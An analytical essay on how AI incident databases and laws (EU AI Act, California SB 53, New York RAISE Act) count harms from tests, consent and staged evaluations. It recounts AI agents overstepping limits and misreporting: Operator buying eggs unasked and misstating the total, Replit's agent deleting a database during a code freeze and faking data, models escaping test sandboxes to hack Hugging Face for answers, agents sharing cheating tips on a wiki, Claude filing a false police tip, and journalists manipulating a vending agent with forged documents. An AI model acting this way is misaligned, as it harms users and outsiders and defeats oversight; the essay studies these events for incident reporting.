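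This is the most direct treatment of live trials in any of the definitions. The test requires consent, but consent doesn't remove the duty to report what goes wrong. If a job applicant agreed to let an experimental system assess an application and the system discriminated unlawfully, the discrimination would still count as an incident. The rule is narrow, however. It would not apply to a newsroom snack machine, which is not a high-risk use, and a loss of a few hundred dollars would not be serious harm to property.

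Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since changed the timetable for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that the amendments were in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

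Lawyers have given different accounts of how the delay affects incident reporting. Before the final adoption, the law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay. Another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, linked the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on this reading its starting date may not have moved. The difference probably matters little for now, because Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, Article 73 has hardly any systems to cover.

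The official guidance also appears to be unfinished, as non-exhaustive searches found only a draft. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In the draft, the Commission aims to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible, but the draft covers only high-risk systems under Article 73.

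A separate rule, Article 55, covers models such as Claude. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The National Law Review noted that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for these models. The same definition of a serious incident applies, so harm to a fictional victim would still not qualify.

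A company may report an event that does not meet the definition. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its AI agents took over a German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, pointed out that nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. The Commission had not named the rule that required the report. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI had signed, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company has some reason to file in doubtful cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judged that another OpenAI incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, was reportable but warned that future incidents may not be.

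A dataset editor should not treat a "serious incident report" as proof of serious harm. The filing is good evidence that something happened and that the company took it seriously, but the editor still has to find out who was harmed and how.

Hennis found that near misses appear nowhere in the AI Act but three times in the code of practice, which expects companies to consider them when they identify risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update reports on their models. Companies therefore have to learn from a wider range of events than they have to report. Some datasets make a similar distinction by recording issues or hazards separately from incidents.

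### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced and expensive general-purpose AI models. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that month, lists four kinds of incident:

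- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- deception by a model against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

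The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only certain kinds of conduct, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so Bard's mistake would not have counted as a catastrophe even if somebody had proved that it caused the whole $100 billion loss.

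Most of the categories on the list require actual harm, partly because late amendments narrowed some of them. The deception clause does not, so what it covers is closer to a hazard. But it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If testers build a scenario to find out whether a model will deceive its developer, and it does, the developer does not have to report the deception as a critical safety incident.

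The committee's analysis does not explain this exception, but it probably exists to protect safety testing. Safety testers try to provoke bad behaviour so that developers can find it before release. If developers had to file a report within 15 days each time testers succeeded, the most careful developers would file the most reports, and a developer that never looked for deception would appear to have the safest models. The threat of investigation and bad publicity might also discourage testing.

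The state can learn about test results in other ways. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Much of the information covered by the exception therefore still reaches the state, but it may be less detailed. For example, a developer can write in a summary that a model sometimes deceived its testers without describing how.

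The main objection is that a test may provide the earliest warning of a dangerous model. In its analysis, the committee cited the Claude blackmail test among its reasons for concern about models that escape human control, and argued that such behaviours "raise substantial concerns" even though researchers had observed them in research settings. Legislators therefore read about a staged event as evidence for a law whose definition of an incident would exclude a similar event. This is consistent, because something can be good evidence of danger without being an accident. But a count of critical safety incidents will miss some of the evidence that persuaded people to collect the reports.

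Another objection is that the words "designed to elicit this behavior" make the exception depend on the purpose of the test. Suppose a developer tests how well a model writes software, and the model unexpectedly disables the monitoring program and hides what it did. The test was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception should not apply. The developer would have to report the behaviour if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and would face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so. But the developer writes the description of the test, and could be tempted to describe its purpose broadly enough for the exception to cover it. An outside auditor might catch this, but legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill.

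The blackmail test would fall outside SB 53 even without the exception. Nobody died or was injured. The model used threats more than deception, and it aimed them at an engineer in a fictional company, not at Anthropic's own controls. The law does include extortion by an AI system without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, but a single case of blackmail would count only if it contributed to harm on an enormous scale.

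The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same deception clause and exception for evaluations, word for word. The exception is also in the amended version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe it has.

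New York's law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. If a university lost control of a frontier model during a study and somebody was hurt, it would not have to file a report under this law, but a company running the same study would. The harm would be the same in both cases, so a dataset meant to record harm should not copy this exemption.

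Both states require a report to include whether the incident was associated with a developer's internal use of a model. A reporting form can therefore record an event's setting even when the setting doesn't determine whether the event counts. Neither state requires a report to include whether the event was a test, perhaps because the exception removes the tests that lawmakers expected to be most common.

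### The definitions compared

The definitions give almost the same result for the blackmail test because it had no real victim. They would give different results if the engineer were real. Suppose an employee had agreed to join an office trial without knowing what would happen, and the model's threat caused severe anxiety that needed medical treatment. The AI Incident Database counts psychological harm, and its guide doesn't exclude harm to people who consented, so an editor could record an incident. The trial would also meet the OECD's definition because it harmed a person's health.

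In the EU, whether a report was required would depend on whether the harm was serious and whether the Act covered the trial. California and New York would probably not require a report, since severe anxiety is unlikely to count as bodily injury and the evaluation exception could keep the deception clause from applying. None of the definitions excludes a harm because the victim consented. In the table below, "not mentioned" means the definition leaves the question open.

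| Definition | Must harm be real? | Does intention matter? | Does consent matter? | Does the setting matter? | Does the blackmail test fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Yes, or it must nearly have happened | No, deliberate harm also counts | Not mentioned | Partly; errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use are normally out | No |
| AI Incident Database: issue | No | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
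| OECD: incident | Yes | No | Not mentioned | No | No |
| OECD: hazard | No, but it must be plausible | No | Not mentioned | No | Probably, if the event includes the model's coming release |
| EU: serious incident | Yes, and usually serious | No | Generally required for real-world tests under Article 60, but does not remove the duty to report | Yes; the Act covers real-world tests but not laboratory tests before release | No |
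| California and New York: incidents based on harm | Yes; death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm | No | Not mentioned | New York exempts academic research at universities | No |
| California and New York: deception against the developer | No, but it must show materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes; an evaluation designed to elicit the deception is exempt | Not mentioned | Yes, because of the evaluation exception; New York also exempts academic research | No |

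## Whether a loss counts when the person who bears it agreed to the trial

None of the written definitions makes an exception for losses borne by people who agreed to a trial, so editors have to decide how much that agreement matters. The newsroom vending machine is the simplest case, because the newspaper knew from the start that it was taking part in a test. Two other events from 2025 are harder to judge. In one, a shopping agent bought eggs for a reviewer who had only asked it to find some, and in the other, a coding agent deleted a database in the middle of an entrepreneur's experiment.

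### Three weeks in the newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic asked The Wall Street Journal to be the first outside organisation to try its AI-run vending machine. Joanna Stern agreed because it sounded fun, she writes in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Andon Labs built and installed the machine, a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to the side and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, only a security camera that Stern attached to the top. Stern also unpacked the deliveries and stocked the shelves.

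The agent took requests through the newsroom's chat app, searched the web for products, ordered them and set the prices. Its instructions were to generate profits, and it started with $1,000. In the first version a human, again Stern, had to approve each purchase. The second version could place orders of up to $80 each without approval.

At first only a handful of people could talk to the agent, and it firmly refused to buy a PlayStation or cigarettes. It became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists had joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then invented a company rule and told the agent it had to stop charging for goods, and all the prices dropped to zero. Around the same time, the agent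 approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

After a week, the newsroom switched to the second version, which had a newer model and a second agent acting as chief executive. For a while the new agent kept prices up. Long then produced a forged company document and fake minutes of a board meeting suspending the chief executive's powers. The shopkeeping agent flagged the papers as a likely fraud, but the chief executive eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. The trial lasted three weeks.

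The size of the loss is unclear. The Journal's headline puts it at hundreds of dollars, while the article says the agent was more than $1,000 "in the red" and then adds that the newsroom returned the PlayStation. A refund for the console could explain much of the difference, but Stern does not give a final balance or say whose money it was. It could have come from Anthropic, Andon Labs or the Journal. Much of the money went toward snacks and gifts for the journalists who had persuaded the agent to give them away.

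Stern thought the trial was a complete disaster, but Anthropic disagreed because the trial was meant to stress-test the agent. Logan Graham, who leads the company's stress testers, called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen. Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the company's staff had begun to lose interest in tricking the agent. The newsroom offered new attackers and "an adversarial environment we didn't control".

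### The earlier trial in Anthropic's office

Anthropic had run a similar shop in its San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. Andon Labs had already published a simulation in which AI models run a vending business, and the two companies wanted to see how the results carried over to a real one. Anthropic reported that employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items, but it gave out many discount codes, sold tungsten cubes at a loss and gave one away. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

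In the office trial, the model's developer tested it at its own office, on its own staff, with a partner that also supplied the goods. Nearly everyone who could lose money had helped to plan the trial. The Journal joined at someone else's invitation, so what the newspaper knew when it agreed matters more.

Anthropic knew a good deal about what could go wrong. Stern wrote that Anthropic had invited the Journal to try a newer and supposedly smarter version. But the first version in the newsroom ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that had lost money in San Francisco, where Anthropic had already seen many of the same problems. Graham also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), a short comment on the Journal's article, assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen.

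This does not show that anyone misled the Journal. Anthropic had published the results of the office trial in June, and a technology journalist could easily have read them. It was also less certain that the newsroom shop would fail, because the shops in Anthropic's offices had since largely stopped having loss-making weeks, with better tools and stricter procedures. Anthropic admitted that this was partly because its staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts. The loss in the newsroom therefore depended on how hard the journalists pressed for them, which nobody could know in advance.

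### How the datasets recorded the loss

The AI Incident Database lists the Journal and Andon Labs as harmed parties, but lists Anthropic only as the developer. If Anthropic supplied the $1,000, the list of harmed parties omits the one that lost the most. Anthropic's stress testers set up the trial to see what would break, so the machine-assigned label "Unintentional" fits them no better than it fits the journalists.

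According to the machine-written explanation in the OECD's record, the journalists' "social engineering", or fraudster-style manipulation, exploited the agent's decision-making and caused harm. The Journal's staff therefore help to cause the loss in this dataset, while the Journal suffers it in the other. Both descriptions are fair, but neither mentions that Anthropic had invited the journalists to do it. Without an invitation, strangers who used forged board minutes to empty a real shop would probably have committed fraud.

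The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025), the monitor's entry for the office trial, reports a loss of over $200. Both entries describe the result as "direct economic harm", but neither addresses whether a company can suffer economic harm from an experiment it designed and paid for.

### Setbacks and wrongs

Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) separates two meanings of "harm". The word can mean a setback to a person's interests, such as losing money or breaking a leg, or it can mean a wrong, which is a violation of the person's rights. The two usually occur together, as when a thief takes a wallet. But if a person freely agrees to something that leaves them worse off, their interests suffer although nobody has violated their rights. Feinberg calls such cases "non-wrongful harms".

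Similarly, under the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, no wrong is done to someone who consents. Feinberg argued that the maxim is most plausible when applied only to wrongs. The Journal's consent can mean that nobody wronged it, but it still lost the money.

For criminal law, Feinberg counted a setback as harm only if it was also a wrong. By that standard, the vending machine loss would not be harm. But Feinberg was asking when the state may punish people, whereas an incident dataset has to cover accidents for which nobody is to blame. If editors required a wrong in every case, they would leave out failures that a careful developer could not have prevented, which may be the ones other developers most need to know about.

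Court cases on consent support keeping the two meanings apart. In *Nettleship v Weston*, an English case from 1971, a learner driver injured her instructor. He had checked that the insurance covered him before he agreed to teach, and the court rejected the argument that he had accepted the risk. In the later case *Morris v Murray*, a man helped a drunk pilot start a plane, flew with him and was injured when it crashed. The court held that the passenger had consented to the danger, so he had no claim. These rulings settled who should pay, and nobody doubted that the accidents had happened and hurt both men.

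### The price of an experiment

A better argument for leaving out the vending machine is that there was no real setback. People who give up money for something they want are not usually harmed. A carmaker that wrecks a car in a crash test loses the car but gets the measurements it paid for. Anthropic likewise got a list of weaknesses to fix, and the Journal got a popular story and, according to Stern, better morale in the newsroom. If the Journal did pay, a few hundred dollars seems cheap for an article that took three weeks to report.

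The participants also helped cause the loss. The PlayStation arrived during the first version of the trial, when a human had to approve purchases. If that rule covered the console, Stern chose not to stop the trial's most extravagant purchase. That looks more like a newspaper spending money on a story than a company losing money to a faulty machine.

This argument depends on the loss staying within what the participants had agreed to spend, and the figures are uncertain. If the final loss was a few hundred dollars, the $1,000 balance covered it, and it is reasonable to call it the cost of the experiment. But the AI Incident Database describes losses "exceeding its initial budget". If that is right, somebody paid more than planned, and the excess is harder to dismiss as part of that cost. An organiser might have expected an overrun and accepted it in advance, but a reader can't tell from the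 published accounts.

A budget also limits only how much money can be lost. Feinberg distinguished agreeing to a certain harm, as someone does who asks a surgeon to remove a healthy hand, from agreeing to a risk, as mountain climbers do. The Journal agreed to a risk, and that kind of agreement covers only the kinds of result the person could reasonably have had in mind. A boxer who consents to punches has not consented to being hit with an iron bar. The newsroom agent offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray. If a stun gun had arrived and injured somebody, Stern's agreement to a vending machine would not have justified the injury.

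How voluntary the consent was also matters. Feinberg thought a choice was fully voluntary only if the person knew all the relevant facts, was under no pressure and could think clearly. Few real choices meet that standard, so he treated voluntariness as a scale and set the required level according to the purpose. An informal yes seems enough for a trial with a small snack budget, but a trial that gives an agent access to a company's payroll would need a much more careful agreement.

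Editors should also be wary of treating a general acceptance of risk as consent to a specific loss. Every company that uses an AI agent has chosen to do so, and most have accepted terms of service warning that it can make mistakes. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that disrupted the company and its customers. PocketOS had chosen to use the agent for routine work, not to test what it might destroy. If a general acceptance of risk were enough to exclude an event, datasets would lose many of their most useful records. Courts may likewise refuse to enforce a general liability waiver that did not tell the signer about the specific risk.

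Consent is a reason to discount a loss only when the person who bore it agreed to the particular trial and the loss was of a kind that the trial risked. On the available evidence, the vending machine case probably meets both conditions.

### The $31 eggs

Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist at The Washington Post, tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It was available as a preview to subscribers paying $200 a month. According to his article *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave it his address and the logins for grocery delivery services.

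Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved to Instacart, another delivery service. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. With a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, the total was $31.43. Operator then told Fowler that the total was $19.68.

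Fowler was a reviewer testing Operator with real money, and he knew that it was an early product. In those respects the test resembles the vending machine trial. But Fowler had agreed to a search, not a purchase. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before it bought anything, and he could reasonably rely on that. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Fowler therefore had not agreed to lose the $31.43 as part of the test.

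Fowler did not agree to the purchase, although somebody could object that he made it possible. He had given Operator access to accounts with saved credit cards, and he admitted that he did not think about the cards at the time. Giving it that access did not give it permission to spend his money. He had also invited it to add eggs to an order, but filling a basket to see the total is an ordinary way to compare delivery costs, so this was not permission to check out.

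The better objection is that the harm was tiny. Fowler received the eggs, so he lost only the difference between $31.43 and what they were worth to him. This is a good reason to rate the event as minor, but it has nothing to do with consent and would apply equally to a customer who was not writing a review.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records the important fact that the purchase was made "without user consent". But it lists "Users of Operator" as harmed parties alongside Fowler, although the only report attached to the record describes one buyer. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation, so other users may have had the same problem. This is good evidence of a wider danger, but it doesn't show that anyone else lost money.

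Fowler also did not try to provoke the failure. Any customer might have made the same request, and the agent would presumably have handled it no differently. The purchase differs little from an unplanned event, except that a journalist was watching.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he at first called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood, and that he spent more than $600 in three and a half days on top of his subscription. On 18 July, he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, and the agent then deleted his database.

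The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing was supposed to change, and had repeated the instruction many times. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and had recovered it by the next day.

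It is debatable whether this was a test. Fortune called it an experiment. SaaStr described the lost material as live business data from an app it was building for its community. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* described the app as a pet project made quickly to test Replit, and called the word "production" an overstatement. The app could have been both a test and a real project, since people often try out a new tool by building something they hope to use.

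Even if it was a test, Lemkin had not agreed to the deletion, and he had explicitly forbidden changes. He had also misunderstood the danger, because he assumed that Replit kept the development database separate from the live one, when they were the same. Feinberg gives the example of someone who sprinkles arsenic on their eggs, thinking it is salt. That person has not chosen to swallow poison. Lemkin similarly chose to experiment on what he took to be a separate copy. His case is less extreme, because his mistake was easier to avoid and he had seen the agent behave badly, but his mistake still weakens any claim that he knowingly put live data at risk.

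Lemkin could consent only to his own losses. The records were about other people and companies, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone asked their permission to give an experimental agent the power to delete their entries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists "end users of the SaaStr database" among the harmed parties, along with SaaStr, Lemkin and developers who use Replit. This is the biggest difference from the vending machine case, which put very little at risk beyond money and snacks.

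Lack of consent does not prove harm, however. None of these accounts identifies an executive or company that suffered from the deletion, and the data was recovered. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the event an incident partly because of "permanent data loss", which contradicts both SaaStr and The Register. The remaining harm is disruption, wasted work and a frightening day for Lemkin.

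For the people listed in the database, the event might be near harm. Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, was a built-in safeguard, and such safeguards normally rule out near harm. But the agent had told Lemkin that the feature would not work, and the data survived because a human ignored that advice. This is much closer to a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. An editor could reasonably decide either way, but to call it near harm, they would need to show that losing the entries permanently would have hurt somebody.

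### What separates the three cases

All three events involved a willing user, a new AI agent and a real loss, and each has a record in the AI Incident Database. They differ in what the user had agreed to and in who else stood to lose something.

| Question | Vending machine | Operator's eggs | Replit's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the loss? | One or more of the organisers; the accounts don't identify which | Fowler | SaaStr and Lemkin, with other people's records at risk |
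| Had they agreed to a trial? | Yes, one meant to find weaknesses | Yes, an ordinary product review | Partly; it was also an attempt to build a real app |
| Was the result within the limits they had set? | Probably, unless the loss exceeded the budget | No, Fowler had asked only for a search | No, Lemkin had forbidden changes |
| Did they understand the risk? | Mostly; the office results were public | Not fully; Fowler overlooked the saved cards | No; Lemkin thought live data was separate |
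| Did anyone try to cause the failure? | Yes | No | No |
| What loss remained? | Probably hundreds of dollars | $31.43, less the value of the eggs | Time and disruption; the data came back |

What matters most is whether the agent broke a limit that the user set or reasonably relied on. If it did, the user's agreement to a trial is no reason to leave the event out. Operator's purchase is therefore a better example of an incident than the vending machine, although the sum was far smaller. If the result stayed within the limits, an editor needs some other reason to call the loss a harm, and should at least record that the harmed party had agreed to the trial.

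Whether a person has accepted the risk can change during a trial. Lemkin went back to Replit on 19 July, after learning that the agent could delete live data and that its account of what it had done was unreliable. If it had then deleted the same database again, his claim that he had not accepted the risk would have been much weaker. His return would not have changed whether the people whose records were in the database had accepted it.

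An editor can often find out a trial's limits by asking the organiser how much money the agent could spend, what it was forbidden to do, and who had agreed to cover any excess. For the vending machine, Anthropic or the Journal could answer in one email, and the editor could then tell whether anyone lost more than they had agreed to risk.

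## When a test harms people outside it

A company can consent to risk its own money or computers in a test, but it can't consent on behalf of strangers who don't know the test is happening. If the test harms them, they are in the same position as bystanders at an ordinary accident. In 2026, tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute all reached people who hadn't agreed to take part. The results ranged from a break-in at another company to one message marked as spam.

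### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

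Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that its models had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The models had also compromised an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

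The experiments also harmed OpenAI itself. The models' activity knocked out one of its internal services on 4 July, and the models later gained control of a research cluster. These losses resemble the one from the newsroom vending machine, because OpenAI had chosen to run the models on its own systems. Hugging Face and the Modal customer had no say in the experiments.

For comparison, Kahn and Forlini mention that earlier in the same week, OpenAI had described other occasions when the same unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Those escapes were a serious warning, but the model didn't get into another company's systems.

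An editor can therefore ask whether a staged event harmed anyone who had not agreed to it. If it did, the fact that it was a test is no reason to leave it out.

Whether such a test counts as an incident doesn't depend on who was at fault. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers tests between April and July 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its machine-written explanation attributes the breaches to a malfunction of the models, but traces the malfunction to misconfigured test environments, which sounds more like human error. A developer needs to know which it was to prevent another case, but the three organisations suffered the same breach either way.

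Goodwill afterwards doesn't change the answer either. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company access to a version of its model with fewer restrictions on cyber defence work. This may have settled matters between the two companies, but Hugging Face hadn't agreed to the break-in beforehand.

### Who found out, and when

People who join a trial usually know whom to call when something goes wrong. Outsiders may not even know that there is a trial. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, contain it and investigate it without knowing that it came from a test:

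| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access, but the company does not yet understand what it implies |
| 9–13 July | The models compromise the Modal customer's application and then Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its models to the attack |
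| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | Reuters reports that the models also compromised a customer of Modal |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

An editor who read only Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would have recorded a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. Five days later, the attack turned out to be someone's test. The harm to Hugging Face had not changed, so it would be odd to delete the record because the attack was a test.

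Both datasets treat the event as an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* has twelve reports attached and is dated 11 July, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account. Its title includes the words "During Cybersecurity Evaluation", so readers can see at once that the event began as a test. The list of harmed parties is less helpful. It names OpenAI and Hugging Face without noting that only OpenAI had chosen to take the risk, and it omits Modal's customer, who is the subject of the attached Reuters article. A researcher counting harmed outsiders from the list would find one, but there were at least two.

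OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* reaches the same classification for a doubtful reason. The machine-written explanation cites "disruption of critical infrastructure", but it doesn't describe any interruption to Hugging Face's services, and it is debatable whether a website for sharing AI models is critical in the way a power grid is. The entry also lists economic or property harm, which fits better because intruders took private data from a company that then had to secure its systems. That harm would be enough to support the classification without the infrastructure claim.

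### A false tip about a murder

Harm to outsiders is much harder to find in a test that Anthropic ran the same month. The company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police site where the public can submit information about unsolved murders, and it filled in the form as if it were a witness.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

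OpenAI had tried to keep its models away from outsiders, whereas Anthropic's test involved them by design. The owners of the random webpages had not agreed to take part. That hardly matters if a model only reads a public page, which has almost no effect on the owner. It matters more if the model submits a form, because somebody may have to read the submission and act on it.

The police told the Associated Press that Claude's false tip had been marked as spam and never reached them (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). They found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

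Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The company therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable".

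This is hard to call actual harm. The police had to search their records and answer questions from the press, but that work resulted from Anthropic's disclosure. If the work of handling a disclosure counted as harm, admitting a harmless mistake could turn it into an incident, which would give organisers a reason to keep quiet. Hugging Face, by contrast, had to deal with a real intruder whether or not OpenAI ever came forward.

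The case for near harm, which the AI Incident Database counts as an incident, is better. The spam filter was outside the AI system, and without it the tip might well have reached a detective. The message was too vague to lead to a wrongful arrest, since it didn't name or describe anyone. But it could have sent an investigator looking for a witness who didn't exist, and because of the delay, Anthropic could not have warned the police for more than ten weeks. A false lead in a murder case seems worse than an ordinary inconvenience.

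An editor could reasonably accept the tip as a minor case of near harm on these grounds. A stricter editor might doubt that a detective would have spent more than a few minutes on it, and file the tip as an issue. It would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, which count near misses as hazards.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The police account supports that judgement for the tip. For most of the other cases, readers cannot ask the organisations involved, because Anthropic withheld their names, partly at their own request.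 An editor should attribute the word "minimal" to Anthropic, which ran the tests.

### The moderators of a German wiki

The false tip was a single message, whereas OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming with few active users. This count comes from a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the agents used the site for roughly two months as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI had set them. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June 2026.

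The moderators had not agreed to the agents' edits just because anyone may edit a wiki. They had invited people to write about programming, and even an open invitation has limits. The Philadelphia police had likewise invited tips from the whole public, but that was not permission to send invented ones. The deletions also show fairly clearly that the moderators did not want the agents' edits.

No published figure shows how much work the agents caused. If a moderator needed ten seconds to check and undo each edit, 15,000 edits would take about 42 hours. The total could be far lower, because deleting one page removes all the edits on it, or higher if the moderators spent time working out who was flooding the site. Even a few evenings of unwanted work harms the people who look after a small wiki enough to count as a minor incident.

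OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so the confirmation doesn't show whether OpenAI told the regulator before or after the Reuters story.

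OpenAI's filing doesn't establish the harm either. The 15,000 edits and the deletions are better evidence, and they would justify a record even if OpenAI had filed nothing.

### People who became part of an experiment

Outsiders can lose money and working time to a test. A test can also deceive them, which makes them subjects of an experiment that nobody asked them to join.

This happened during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with several models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the models did not have to escape from anything. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

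In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers to accept it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, which depended on people being vigilant.

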